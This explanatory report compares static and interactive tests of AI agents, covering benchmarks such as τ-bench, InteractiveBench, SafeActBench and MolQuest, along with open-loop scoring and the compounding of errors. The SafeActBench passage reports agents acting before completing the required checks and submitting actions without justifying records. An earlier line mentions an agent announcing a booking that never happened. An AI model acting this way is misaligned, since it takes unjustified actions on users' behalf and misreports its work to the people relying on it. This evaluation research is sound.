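# Static and Interactive Tests of AI Agents: How Test Format Distorts Measured Capability

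## Agents, environments and what makes a test static or interactive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. The tool may be a web browser, a command line, a shop's order system or a robot arm. The agent's environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or change, such as files, websites, networks, users and physical objects.

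Researchers and companies use benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them, to measure what agents can do. The older kind of benchmark suits a model that only answers questions. The tester supplies a fixed input, the model gives one reply, and a grader compares the reply with a reference. Such a test is static, meaning that the model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In an interactive test, the agent's actions change what it observes next.

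Static tests became the norm for sensible reasons. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed datasets made it practical to compare many models. Scores on single outputs are also easy to read and repeat. But an agent takes a series of actions, each in a situation that its earlier actions helped create, and a model that answers fixed questions well may or may not be good at this. Tests need to measure how far the two formats disagree, in which direction and for which models.

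### The agent's loop

At any moment the environment is in some state *s*, which is the set of facts about it, many of them hidden from the agent. The agent has only an observation *o*, say a web page or the output of a command. It picks an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state *s′* and returns a new observation, and the cycle starts over. In symbols, one step is

(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*)

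and the whole sequence *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, … is the trajectory. Because the state is hidden, the latest observation is rarely enough to act on. A competent agent draws on the whole history, and will sometimes act purely to find something out. (Mathematicians call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process.) A static test is the special case in which *o*₂ is the same whatever *a*₁ was, and so on down the line. Often there is no *o*₂ at all.

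*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The model under test acts as the customer service agent, and a second language model plays the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) labels the two parts of the hidden state *S*_db, the shop's database, and *S*_user, which covers who the customer is, what they have revealed and how far the conversation has got.

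In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent starts with almost none of the facts it needs. The shop's policy requires an identity check, so the agent asks for an email address or a name and zip code, enters the answer in a lookup tool and gets back a customer number. It then fetches the order. Both calls give the agent information without changing the database. The order has the status "delivered", and the policy permits only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. In that case she would want to hear how much each option saves and choose the one that saves more. This preference is in the simulated customer's instructions, which the agent cannot read, so it has to learn it through the conversation.

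The two figures are $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. The agent reports them, gets an explicit yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the item and a credit card. If the card were not on file, the tool would return an error and the agent could try again. With the right card, the status changes to "return requested", which rules out the exchange. An agent that had rushed into the exchange would have permanently ruled out the return, however well it reasoned afterwards.

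A script then compares the final database with the single correct one and checks that both figures appear in the agent's messages. The conversation can reach that point in many ways because the simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, but the database responds identically to identical calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, calls the final state of the environment the "outcome" and distinguishes it from the transcript. The two can differ, since an agent may announce a booking when the database holds no reservation.

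A tester can easily make the same task static by freezing a good conversation just before the last tool call, showing it to a model and asking for the call. This checks whether the model can fill in an order number and a card correctly, but not whether it can check the customer's identity, notice the conflict between the two requests or draw out the customer's preference, because those steps are already done in the conversation. Some older datasets for testing dialogue systems worked roughly this way, using conversations that Yao and colleagues describe as "pre-collected".

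### Five properties behind one word

Researchers do not use "interactive" consistently. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, lists two simulated web benchmarks, MiniWoB and WebShop, as static. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the same two as examples of dynamic evaluation, a category that also includes monitoring agents after release. Both benchmarks are interactive in the sense defined above, because the agent clicks and types on pages that respond. Part of the confusion is that "interactive" covers five properties, and a test can have some of them without the others.

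In an interactive test, the agent's observations must at least depend on its actions. Searching a frozen archive meets this minimum and perhaps little more, because the agent's queries determine which documents it reads but do not change the archive.

A change persists when an action alters the state and its effect remains at later steps, as with the return that rules out the exchange. This persistence makes some mistakes hard to recover from.

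Feedback is information that the environment returns about an action, such as an error message, a test result or a user's reply. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) includes a case that involves almost only feedback, in which a model works on logic and mathematics problems by asking a judge a limited number of questions. The model learns from the judge's answers but has no outside world to change.

Some environments also change by themselves. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, events occur in a set of simulated consumer apps while the agent is still working, so slow deliberation can hurt its performance. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting was the strongest model overall in the original results, scoring 42%, but it failed on the time-sensitive tasks. In VendingBench, the clock advances only when the agent acts, so the agent can take as long as it likes over each decision. According to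 *ARE* (2025), which describes the software underneath Gaia2, new events in VendingBench, such as customer purchases, arrive in one batch every simulated morning.

Finally, other parties may respond to the agent. In τ-bench, a simulated customer replies in words. The successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom support tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in these tasks can also call tools, so both the customer and the agent may change the state.

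A test is interactive if and only if the agent's observations depend on its actions. Tests also differ in the remaining properties, and success on a test with one of them is weak evidence of success on a test with another. Xuan and colleagues use nearly the same criterion, requiring that what the system encounters next depend at least partly on its earlier behaviour. They add that this dependence must matter for the evaluation, so they exclude tool calls that amount to hidden computation. For example, a model that uses a calculator during an exam question determines the number it reads next, but the exam does not change. They also exclude private reasoning of any length and dialogues whose later prompts the tester wrote in advance.

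*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives another version of the criterion, in which a model's actions must influence future states, observations or rewards "beyond a single test instance". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude the refund task, because its database is reset for each run. This is presumably unintended, and the looser reading is more useful.

### Hard cases

The criterion settles several cases that look ambiguous.

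| Test | Observations depend on actions | Changes persist | Feedback | Changes by itself | Others respond | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a simulated customer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | interactive |
| Fixed coding tasks in a working repository | yes | yes | yes | no | no | interactive |
| Recorded website, graded click by click | no | no | no | no | no | static |
| Question about today's news, answered without acting | no | no | no | yes | no | static |
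| Code that runs only for grading | no | no | no | no | no | static |

A fixed set of tasks can be run as either a static or an interactive test, depending on how the tester presents them. SWE-bench Verified is a fixed list of problem reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes if it repairs the failing tests without breaking any others. Anthropic's guide describes tracking agents on a "static bank of tasks". But the test is interactive when an agent works inside the repository, because the agent opens files, edits them and runs the program, and each step determines what it reads next. The test becomes static if the tester pastes the same report and the relevant files into a single prompt and asks for one patch. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) includes a conversion of this kind, with the same 120 tasks run once in a live environment and once as a fixed sequence of images.

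A test built from recorded websites can look interactive but be static. Mind2Web is a collection of web tasks made up of saved pages and a full record of how a person moved through them. The model being tested sees one page after another and proposes a click on each, but the next page comes from the recording, whichever link the model chose. The grader then compares each proposed click with the recorded one. Hu and colleagues rightly call this static, but they are less convincing when they tie the label to cached copies of websites in general. A cached copy can still be interactive if the agent can move around in it and its clicks have their normal effects.

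A question about today's news is hard to reuse because the correct answer may change from one day to the next. The test is still static if the model simply replies, since the model has no influence on what it sees. If the model is allowed to search the web first, its queries determine what evidence it gets, so the test is interactive.

The last case is common in programming benchmarks. A model writes a function, and once it has finished, the grader runs the function against hidden tests without showing the model the results. If the model receives the error messages and gets a second attempt, the same exercise becomes interactive.

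### How common interactive tests have become

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) gives the broadest count so far of how researchers design these tests. Wang used a classifier and then a language model to search about 1.15 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026, identify 14,767 that introduce or substantially update a benchmark for language models, and label the design of each. The labeling rules agree with the classification above. Wang specifies that "Fixed tasks can require interaction" and that running submitted code for scoring does not by itself make the system under test an agent.

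In January–August 2024, 160 of 1,683 papers (9.5%) had an interactive test. The share rose to 15.4% in the same months of 2025 and 28.2% (1,615 of 5,733) in 2026. The share with a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states barely changed, from 95.7% in 2024 to 95.0% in 2026. The share with both rose from 7.8% to 25.1%, so by 2026 about nine in ten papers with an interactive test also had a fixed collection. Wang's example is Asuka-Bench, which has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets the agent revise its program after an evaluator has tried it in a browser. The number of papers without an interactive test also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,100.

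These figures are less precise than they look. Wang checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure the accuracy of the design labels. The main trend still looks safe, because the rise of 18.7 percentage points would shrink to 8.7 if 5% of the labels in each period were wrong in the least favourable direction. The small dip in fixed collections could easily be noise. A paper that presents two separate tests can receive both labels even if neither test fits both, which probably inflates the overlap somewhat. The count also covers proposed benchmarks, so one that nobody ever ran has the same weight as a famous one.

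### Confounds, harnesses and correlations

If a runner beats a personal best in new shoes but on a downhill course, no one can tell from the time what the shoes contributed, because the slope changed too. The slope is a confound, a factor that varies along with the thing being measured, so that an observer can mistake its effect for that thing's effect.

When a test misstates an agent's ability, the usual suspected cause is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and step limits. Anthropic's guide calls this an agent harness and reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs and grades the tasks. A score always reflects the model and agent harness together. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harnesses can differ. One widely used tool-use benchmark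 has a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the output format, while the prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose harness, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. A misplaced comma in a tool call can count as a failure under a strict harness but not under a lenient one.

Zhu and colleagues propose comparing models the way engineers compare wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where they hold the air density, temperature and flow speed constant and change only the wing. This requirement doesn't extend to other comparisons, and a company choosing between two finished products would want to see each in its own harness.

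Comparisons of format need the same care, because switching from a static to an interactive test also tends to add tools and a step limit, lengthen the prompt and change the grader. The format effect is the difference in a model's score on the same tasks when only the format changes.

When researchers ask whether two tests agree across many models, they mostly report correlations. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, uses the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it measures only how similarly the two tests order the models. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, and in the simple two-variable case it is the square of *r*. *Correlation analysis in clinical and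 experimental studies* (Miot, 2018) gives the example of an *r* of 0.7, which corresponds to an R² of 49%.

These correlations don't measure how much higher or lower models score on one format than the other. If every model scored exactly thirty points lower on the interactive version of a test, both kinds of correlation would still be 1. Even when the correlation is high, two models can rank in opposite orders on the two formats, and that may be the one comparison a buyer cares about. Miot also warns against extrapolating a correlation beyond the range and population that produced it. This warning is especially relevant to AI agents because the models change every few months.

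## When test format distorts a comparison: the same tasks run both ways

Suppose a company wants a model to act as an agent but can find only scores from static tests. The argument against relying on those scores has three premises.

1. On the same tasks, models score differently in the two formats.
2. The difference is larger for some models than for others.
3. Deployment has the features of interactive tests that cause the difference.

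If the format affects scores and deployment resembles the interactive format, static scores will mislead a company about how often the agent will succeed. If the difference also varies by model, they may mislead it about which model to choose. A company can often deal with an error in the success rate, for example by running a small trial before launch, but if the ranking is wrong, it runs that trial on the wrong model.

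### Equal and unequal drops

The role of the second premise is easiest to see in symbols. Write the score of model *m* in format *f* as

*S*(*m*, *f*) = μ + *M*(*m*) + *F*(*f*) + *I*(*m*, *f*)

where μ is the average over all models and formats, *M* is how far the model stands above or below that average, and *F* is how much easier or harder the format is for everyone. The last term, *I*, is whatever this particular model gains or loses in this particular format. (Statisticians call it an interaction, which has nothing to do with interactive tests.) The difference between models A and B in one format is then

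*S*(A, *f*) − *S*(B, *f*) = [*M*(A) − *M*(B)] + [*I*(A, *f*) − *I*(B, *f*)]

and *F* has cancelled out. If A scores 70 and B scores 60 on a static test and both lose 25 points interactively, A still leads, 45 to 35. If A loses 30 points and B only 15, B leads, 45 to 40. This is a rank reversal, a case in which one format puts A above B and the other puts B above A. Unequal drops only cause a reversal if the inequality is larger than the original lead.

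*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition of this kind to study harnesses, and the same algebra applies to formats. It uses the logarithm of the odds of success instead of percentages. A model that scores 10% cannot lose 30 points, so two models may lose different numbers of points only because their starting scores differ. Uneven drops in percentage points are therefore weaker evidence for the second premise than rank reversals, which compression at the ends of the scale cannot produce.

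### Is interaction a nuisance or part of the ability?

One might object that an agent's job includes deciding what to look up and noticing when a step has failed. On this view, the lower interactive score is the correct one, and there is no separate ability for the format to distort.

Whether this is right depends on the claim the score is used to support. Hardy and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for harnesses, whose effects count when a buyer compares finished products but are error when a researcher ranks the models themselves. Using the same data, the nine benchmarks in their main analysis have a reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.94 to 0.99 for comparing products and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models.

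The right test for a model that handles a company's refunds depends on the model's job. If staff attach all the relevant records to each proposed refund and the model only approves or rejects it, a static test is the right one, and an interactive score could easily make the model look worse than it is. If the model has to find the records and issue the refund, the company needs an interactive test. Both scores are fine when used for the right job, which is a good reason for Wang's caution against treating static and interactive tests as successive eras.

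Even if the objection is right, researchers still need to control for the confounds that come with a change of format, such as a new question or a different grader. Three groups ran the same tasks in both formats in 2026, with varying success at holding everything else constant.

### Do scores differ on the same tasks?

InteractiveBench, the benchmark in *InteractiveWorld*, tests an assistant that talks to a person wearing smart glasses. The assistant sees what the wearer sees and gives advice. A second model (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments) plays the wearer and acts on the advice in a simulated home or workplace. The benchmark has 20 tasks in each of six families, 120 in total: guidance through a procedure, planning, accessibility for blind users, making decisions, preventing mistakes and finding objects. The assistant passes a task only if the final state meets every requirement,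 for example that the pie is in the oven, the door is closed and the oven is running. The simulated wearer completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

The researchers, from Meta and Duke University, made the static version by cutting each recorded episode just before the assistant had to respond and attaching one short question. In one interactive task, the assistant has to help the wearer fetch two bottles of coconut milk. The static question is where the bottles are, and the correct answer is that one is in the kitchen refrigerator and the other is on a table in the garden. A language model judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer.

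Eight models took both versions: three Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, Gemini, and Meta's Muse Spark. The static column below shows the average score across the six families, and the changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Static (%) | Interactive (%) | Change (points) | Interactive with partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7 | 41.7 | −20.0 | 54.8 |
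| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3 | 31.7 | −26.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 | 30.8 | −27.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5 | 30.0 | −27.5 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2 | 33.3 | −20.8 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 20.8 | −30.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | 20.0 | −30.8 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 28.3 | −10.8 | 41.7 |

All eight models scored lower on the interactive tasks, by 24 points on average. This drop is too consistent to be chance, but more than the format changed. A static guidance question covers only the next useful instruction, such as closing a staff locker before visitors arrive, while the interactive task includes everything that comes afterwards as well. Interactive grading is also stricter, because an assistant that meets nine of ten requirements fails the task.

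The last column of the table gives the average share of requirements that each model met. On this measure, the average drop shrinks from 24 points to 11, and Opus 4.8 does slightly better interactively than statically. Partial credit is not exactly equivalent to a correct static answer, so 11 points is not a more accurate estimate of the format effect than 24. But more than half of the 24-point gap depends on whether the grading gives partial credit.

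The drop also differs greatly between families. Averaged over the eight models, it is 39 points for prevention, 31 for guidance, 29 for planning, 21 each for accessibility and finding, and only 4 for decisions. On prevention, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% to 15%. Part of the prevention drop probably comes from the wording of the static question, which was whether to stop the user and what was wrong. In one episode, a baker is about to put dough in the oven without first scoring an X in it. Being asked whether to interrupt is a strong hint that something is wrong. The interactive assistant gets no such hint and has to notice the mistake and speak up in time.

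On decision tasks, four of the eight models did at least as well interactively as in the static test. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 70% to 85%, but that is only three more successes out of 20 and could be luck. A small gap is unsurprising here because many decision tasks come down to one judgement about a scene, such as which supplier is cheaper, so the static question leaves out little of the work. An interactive assistant can also ask the wearer to turn a package over and show the label, which the models sometimes did without being instructed to.

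*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, which produces an even larger gap. The benchmark's tasks come from areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance, and the agent must look up records before it changes anything. Lin and colleagues ran 100 single-action tasks in both formats. In the static version, the model received a complete set of evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permissible. In the interactive version, it found the evidence, worked out the action and submitted it. The team tested three configurations, each a model paired with a harness.

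In the Inspect harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95% on the static version and 52% on the interactive one, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 97% and 28%. In the ZCode harness, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and 33%. Every proposed action in the static version was valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. To check whether the models were doing this, Lin and colleagues added 24 invalid actions per configuration, and all three configurations rejected all 24.

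More seriously, success meant different things in the two versions. An interactive run failed if the agent acted before establishing every required fact, even if the action turned out to be correct. For example, an agent might read the amount $49.99 from one charge and then refund a different charge that happened to be for the same amount. The rule is sensible for refunds, but the static version had no equivalent, because the model had all the evidence from the start.

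Lin and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using three variants of each of 33 tasks. The right decision was to allow the proposed action in the first variant, where it was valid; block it in the second, where a detail was wrong; and defer in the third, where a decisive record was missing. A model that approved everything would now score 33%. In both formats, the model saw the proposed action and only had to decide on it. The researchers selected the evidence for the static version, while the interactive agent had to retrieve its own.

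In seven of the eight configurations with enough data, the static advantage was between 5.1 and 22.2 points. The eighth, GLM in the Inspect harness, scored 10.1 points higher interactively. The two Qwen configurations had too many infrastructure failures to yield an estimate. For DeepSeek in Inspect, the static advantage was 11.1 points, compared with 43.0 in the first experiment, and for GLM in ZCode it was 13.1, compared with 66.0. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that retrieving evidence accounts for only a modest part of the original gap. Most of the gap probably comes from having to construct the action and from the stricter rule for success.

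The two extreme results in this control seem to come largely from invalid outputs, which are answers in a form that the grader could not accept and counted as wrong. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect produced 5 invalid outputs in the static format and 24 in the interactive one, while GLM in Inspect produced 23 and 1. Without these outputs, Claude was right in 94 of 94 static cases and 72 of 75 interactive ones, so its gap shrinks from 22 points to 4. GLM was right in 73 of 76 static cases and 83 of 98 interactive ones, so its 10-point interactive advantage becomes an 11-point static advantage. These figures are only indicative, because the omitted cases may have been harder than average, but the control's one reversal, GLM's interactive advantage, still looks like a formatting problem.

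So far the static format has nearly always been the easier one. *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a chemistry benchmark, is an exception. A model has to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from laboratory measurements, such as its mass and its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which give information about the surroundings of individual atoms. The 530 molecules come from recent chemistry papers, and an answer counts only if it matches the true structure exactly. In the static version, the model receives all the measurements at once. In the interactive version, it requests them one by one from a menu of simulated instruments and decides when to stop.

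Across 12 models, mostly from late 2025, scores were on average 0.3 points lower in the interactive format than in the static one, which is effectively no difference. But seven models improved and five got worse, some in each group by a large amount.

If the first premise is only that scores differ between formats, it therefore holds for most of the models in these experiments. But the interactive score is not always lower, and none of the raw gaps can be attributed to format alone.

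### Does the difference vary by model?

MolQuest gives the clearest support for the second premise. Qwen3 Max, from Alibaba, rose from 4.7% on the static version to 15.3% on the interactive one, where it had to request the data itself. Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, fell from 20.6% to 11.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.1 points. Kimi therefore led Qwen by 16 points on the static version but trailed it by 4 on the interactive one. The top-ranked model also changed, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, but Pro's static lead was only five molecules and could be chance.

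It is surprising that interaction helped any model, because MolQuest is interactive only in the minimal sense, like a search of a frozen archive. The measurements already exist, and an agent that requested all of them would end up with the same data as the static model, so Qwen's gain did not come from extra measurements. Han and colleagues suggest that taking the data in stages gives the model less to keep track of and leads to better step-by-step reasoning. Their results partly fit this explanation. The molecular formula was in the static data, yet only 14% of Qwen's static answers had the correct number of each kind of atom, compared with 48% in the interactive version.

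But the prompts also differed. The interactive prompt included a suggested workflow, which was to get the formula, estimate the number of rings and double bonds, and form a first hypothesis before turning to the spectra. The static prompt contained no such advice. Qwen may have benefited from the workflow rather than the interaction, and nobody can tell which without running the static version with the same advice.

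The losses raise a similar problem. Han and colleagues attribute them to weak planning, but their two descriptions of Kimi's behaviour are hard to reconcile. They group it with models that often make redundant requests, but also write that it submits answers too early. The second description fits the data better, since Kimi averaged 3.9 rounds per molecule, the second fewest of the 12 models. The interactive prompt told models that every request costs time and money and that they should make as few as possible. A model that followed this instruction too strictly would lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to its ability to plan. However, making few requests does not by itself explain the losses, because GPT-5.2 used even fewer rounds and gained 4.3 points.

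On InteractiveBench, scores drop by 11 to 31 points. Five of the 28 pairs of models change order between the formats, and one is tied on the static version. Claude Opus 5 moves from fifth place to second, overtaking two GPT models and Muse Spark, and Claude Opus 4.8 moves from last to sixth. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.52.

That correlation depends heavily on Opus 4.8. Among the other seven models, it is 0.89. Opus 4.8 is unusual mainly because it did so badly on the static version, where it got 25% on accessibility while every other model got at least 50%. Chance could also account for many of the smaller differences, since each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The difference between two models' drops involves four scores, so its standard error could be as high as 9 points. Only the differences between Opus 4.8's drop and those of the two models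 that fell furthest are more than twice that. InteractiveBench is thus good evidence that static scores overstate success on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that they put the models in the wrong order.

In SafeActBench's first experiment, the static scores were too high to distinguish the models well. In the same harness, DeepSeek and GLM scored 95% and 97% on the static test, but 52% and 28% on the interactive one. The two-point static difference, on 100 cases, is too small to be convincing evidence that the ranking reversed. But a buyer who looked only at the static scores would have thought the models equally good, even though DeepSeek completed nearly twice as many tasks in the interactive test.

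A fourth study, *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests one part of interaction, the exchange with a user. It compares two interactive formats in which the agent works at a command line and sees the results of its commands. In one, the agent gets the full specification at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals it gradually, corrects the agent and changes some requirements. Both formats use the same 101 tasks, starting files and final check, but agents get more time when there is a user.

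With 11 models in one harness, the mean pass rate was 47.4% without a user and 46.8% with one. Yet 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success, and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Some of this is randomness, since two runs of the same agent under the same conditions also disagree quite often. The results for particular models are harder to attribute to randomness. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Qwen3.8 Max rose from 45.5% to 61.2% when the user was present, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 58.5% to 49.5%, reversing their order. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, however, both models changed by only about a point.

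The format effect differs between models, as the second premise says, but it can also depend on the harness for the same model. This happened with Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol in Liu and colleagues' experiment and with GLM in SafeActBench. A buyer therefore cannot correct a published static score by subtracting a standard amount for each model.

### Does deployment share the causes?

The third premise is the hardest to test, because it requires knowing what causes the difference. On InteractiveBench, task length is one possible cause. The researchers measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Counting the model's own actions would have been misleading, because failing models tend to take aimless actions until they run out of steps. Within each family, the researchers scaled length from 0 for the shortest task to 1 for the longest. Success fell by 43 percentage points across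 that range (95% confidence interval 29 to 58). They fitted a separate curve for each of eight models in each of six families, and 45 of the 48 curves sloped downwards.

They call the result provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some outcomes from saved records. Length itself may not be the cause, because longer tasks also tend to involve more searching, more objects and stricter safety requirements. Small errors may also compound over a long sequence. But the result fits the pattern across families. The gap was smallest on decisions, which often need a single judgement, and much larger on guidance and planning, which need many steps.

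Poor memory may be another cause of failure. In failed runs, 70% to 86% of each model's first errors involved misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. In a small experiment, the researchers then let three of the models keep a written record of what they had seen. This raised all three models' scores on prevention and finding by 5 to 15 points, but on planning it helped none of them and lowered two models' scores by 5 points. Forgetting probably causes some failures when the assistant has to remember an open fridge or a misplaced bottle, but keeping notes did not help with the longer procedures.

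In SafeActBench the main cause seems to be that agents do not finish investigating. Lin and colleagues tested ten configurations on the full set of 131 single-action tasks. Among runs in which the agent tried to act, it did so before completing the required checks 37% to 67% of the time. When agents did complete the checks first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. This is close to the static scores, and it makes sense that it should be, since a static test with all the evidence attached starts from the point at which the checks are complete. (The agents may also have completed the checks more often on easier tasks, which would flatter the second figure.)

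Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from each of 43 tasks, so that the agent could no longer justify the action. Agents in three configurations still submitted the action in about half of the completed runs. Business records sometimes go missing, and a static test that always supplies a complete file would not reveal this behaviour.

Some of these causes are bound to be present in deployment, where smart-glasses assistants will have to help with long tasks and remember things that are out of view. It is less certain that real people behave like the simulated wearer. InteractiveBench tested this by having three people take the wearer's role on 36 of the tasks, with four assistants. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 13 tasks with the simulated wearer and 15, 16 and 15 with the three people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the four, completed 7 with the simulated wearer and 8, 8 and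 7 with the people. Fable 5.1 came first with every wearer, but the order of Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the wearer.

With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the simulated wearer and a person had the same outcome on 84% of tasks on average, and two people had the same outcome on 85%. This suggests that the simulated wearer is a reasonable substitute for the people in this test, although the sample was small. But those people were operating a body inside the simulator and had agreed to follow instructions. A cook at home may ignore the assistant or start several steps before it finishes describing the first.

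For the other two benchmarks, whether the third premise holds depends on how the organisation sets up the work. If a company's software collects the records before the model sees the case, as in the first refund arrangement above, SafeActBench's interactive scores reflect a problem the company has already removed. If the agent has to investigate for itself, static accuracy of 95% to 99% is badly misleading about its chances. Similarly, MolQuest's interactive format suits a laboratory that wants a model to choose its experiments. For a chemist who already has every spectrum and pastes them all into one prompt, the static score is the relevant one, and it would be a mistake to reject Kimi K2 Thinking in favour of Qwen3 Max because of the interactive score.

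## Matching a recorded path versus acting freely: computer use and driving

The static tests in the previous experiments mostly required a model to give an answer or a verdict. Tests of agents that operate phones, websites and cars often use open-loop scoring, which compares the model's actions step by step with an expert's recorded ones, as Mind2Web does. In closed-loop scoring, the test executes the model's actions, so they affect what happens next. Phone-agent researchers usually call the two methods offline and online evaluation.

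*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AndroidWorld, a closed-loop benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps. The agent has to look at a picture of a receipt in a gallery app and copy the transactions into a new file in a note-taking app. If it opens the wrong picture, it has to notice and go back. In an open-loop version, the next recorded screen would show the right receipt whatever the agent had tapped. The open-loop version could also be too strict. An agent might well succeed by creating the file before looking at the receipt, but if the recorded expert began with the gallery, the grader would count the agent's first action as wrong.

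### Errors in opposite directions

Open-loop scoring therefore doesn't measure how a mistake affects later steps, because every step starts again from the expert's position. It also marks valid actions wrong if the expert did not take them. A simple model shows how large both errors can be.

Suppose an agent chooses a valid action with probability *p* at each of *T* steps, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success is then *p*^*T*. With *p* = 0.95 and *T* = 20, this is about 36%. If the recording matches only a share *a* = 0.9 of the agent's valid actions, the agent matches the recording on *pa* = 85.5% of steps, but on all 20 steps only (*pa*)^*T* of the time, or about 4%.

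If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the probability that a step turns out well rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.7, it reaches 98.5%, and the probability of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 74%.

| What the tester reports | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop step accuracy | *pa* | 85.5% |
| Open-loop task success (every step must match) | (*pa*)^*T* | 4% |
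| Closed-loop success without recovery | *p*^*T* | 36% |
| Closed-loop success with recovery | (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)^*T* | 74% |

All four figures describe the same agent, apart from its ability to recover. Open-loop scoring can make the agent look much better or much worse than it is, depending on whether the tester reports steps or whole tasks. Studies that seem to disagree about the direction of the format effect have often reported different rows of this table.

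A recovery rate of 70% is realistic for current phone agents. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones, giving each task in both a brief and a detailed wording. They first mapped each app's screens and the actions that connect them, so they could tell when an agent had left every known route to its goal. Agents recovered from between 56% and 86% of these departures, depending on the model and the wording, and a successful recovery took about two steps on average. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% contained at least one departure or a loop of repeated actions, so a grader that required every action to match a recording would have failed them.

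An agent that returns to a valid route can still fail the task later. A high recovery rate also doesn't mean that an agent is good overall. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but the lowest recovery rate. It strayed less often than nearly all the other models, so it had less need to recover, and the mistakes it did make may have been unusually hard to undo.

### Why one mistake leads to others

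The formula *p*^*T* assumes that a mistake ends the task. In practice the agent carries on, but the mistake may put it in a situation unlike any it learned from, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), where imitation learning means training a model to copy an expert's recorded actions.

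Suppose that the model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and that each badly handled step costs at most 1. In the worst case, a mistake at the first step spoils all *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

ε[*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as ε*T*² above the expert's own cost. If ε is 1%, the sum above comes to 0.55 bad steps for a task of 10 steps and 2.1 for a task of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible damage.

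Interactive training can reduce this growth. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the model reached, and the model learns from these corrections. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the model reaches instead of those the expert reaches, so the expected number of mistakes is ε*T*. If each mistake takes at most *u* steps to correct, the expected total is at most *u*ε*T* steps, which grows only linearly with *T*. This improvement requires that mistakes can be corrected. If an agent has sent money to the wrong account, knowing what the expert would do next may not help.

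The theorem is about training, but it also reveals a limit of open-loop tests. Such a test measures ε in the expert's situations. For the same ε, the total error over *T* steps could be near ε*T* if the model recovers at once, or near ε*T*²/2 if it never does. Over 20 steps, the second total is about ten times the first, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

### Step accuracy and task success on phones

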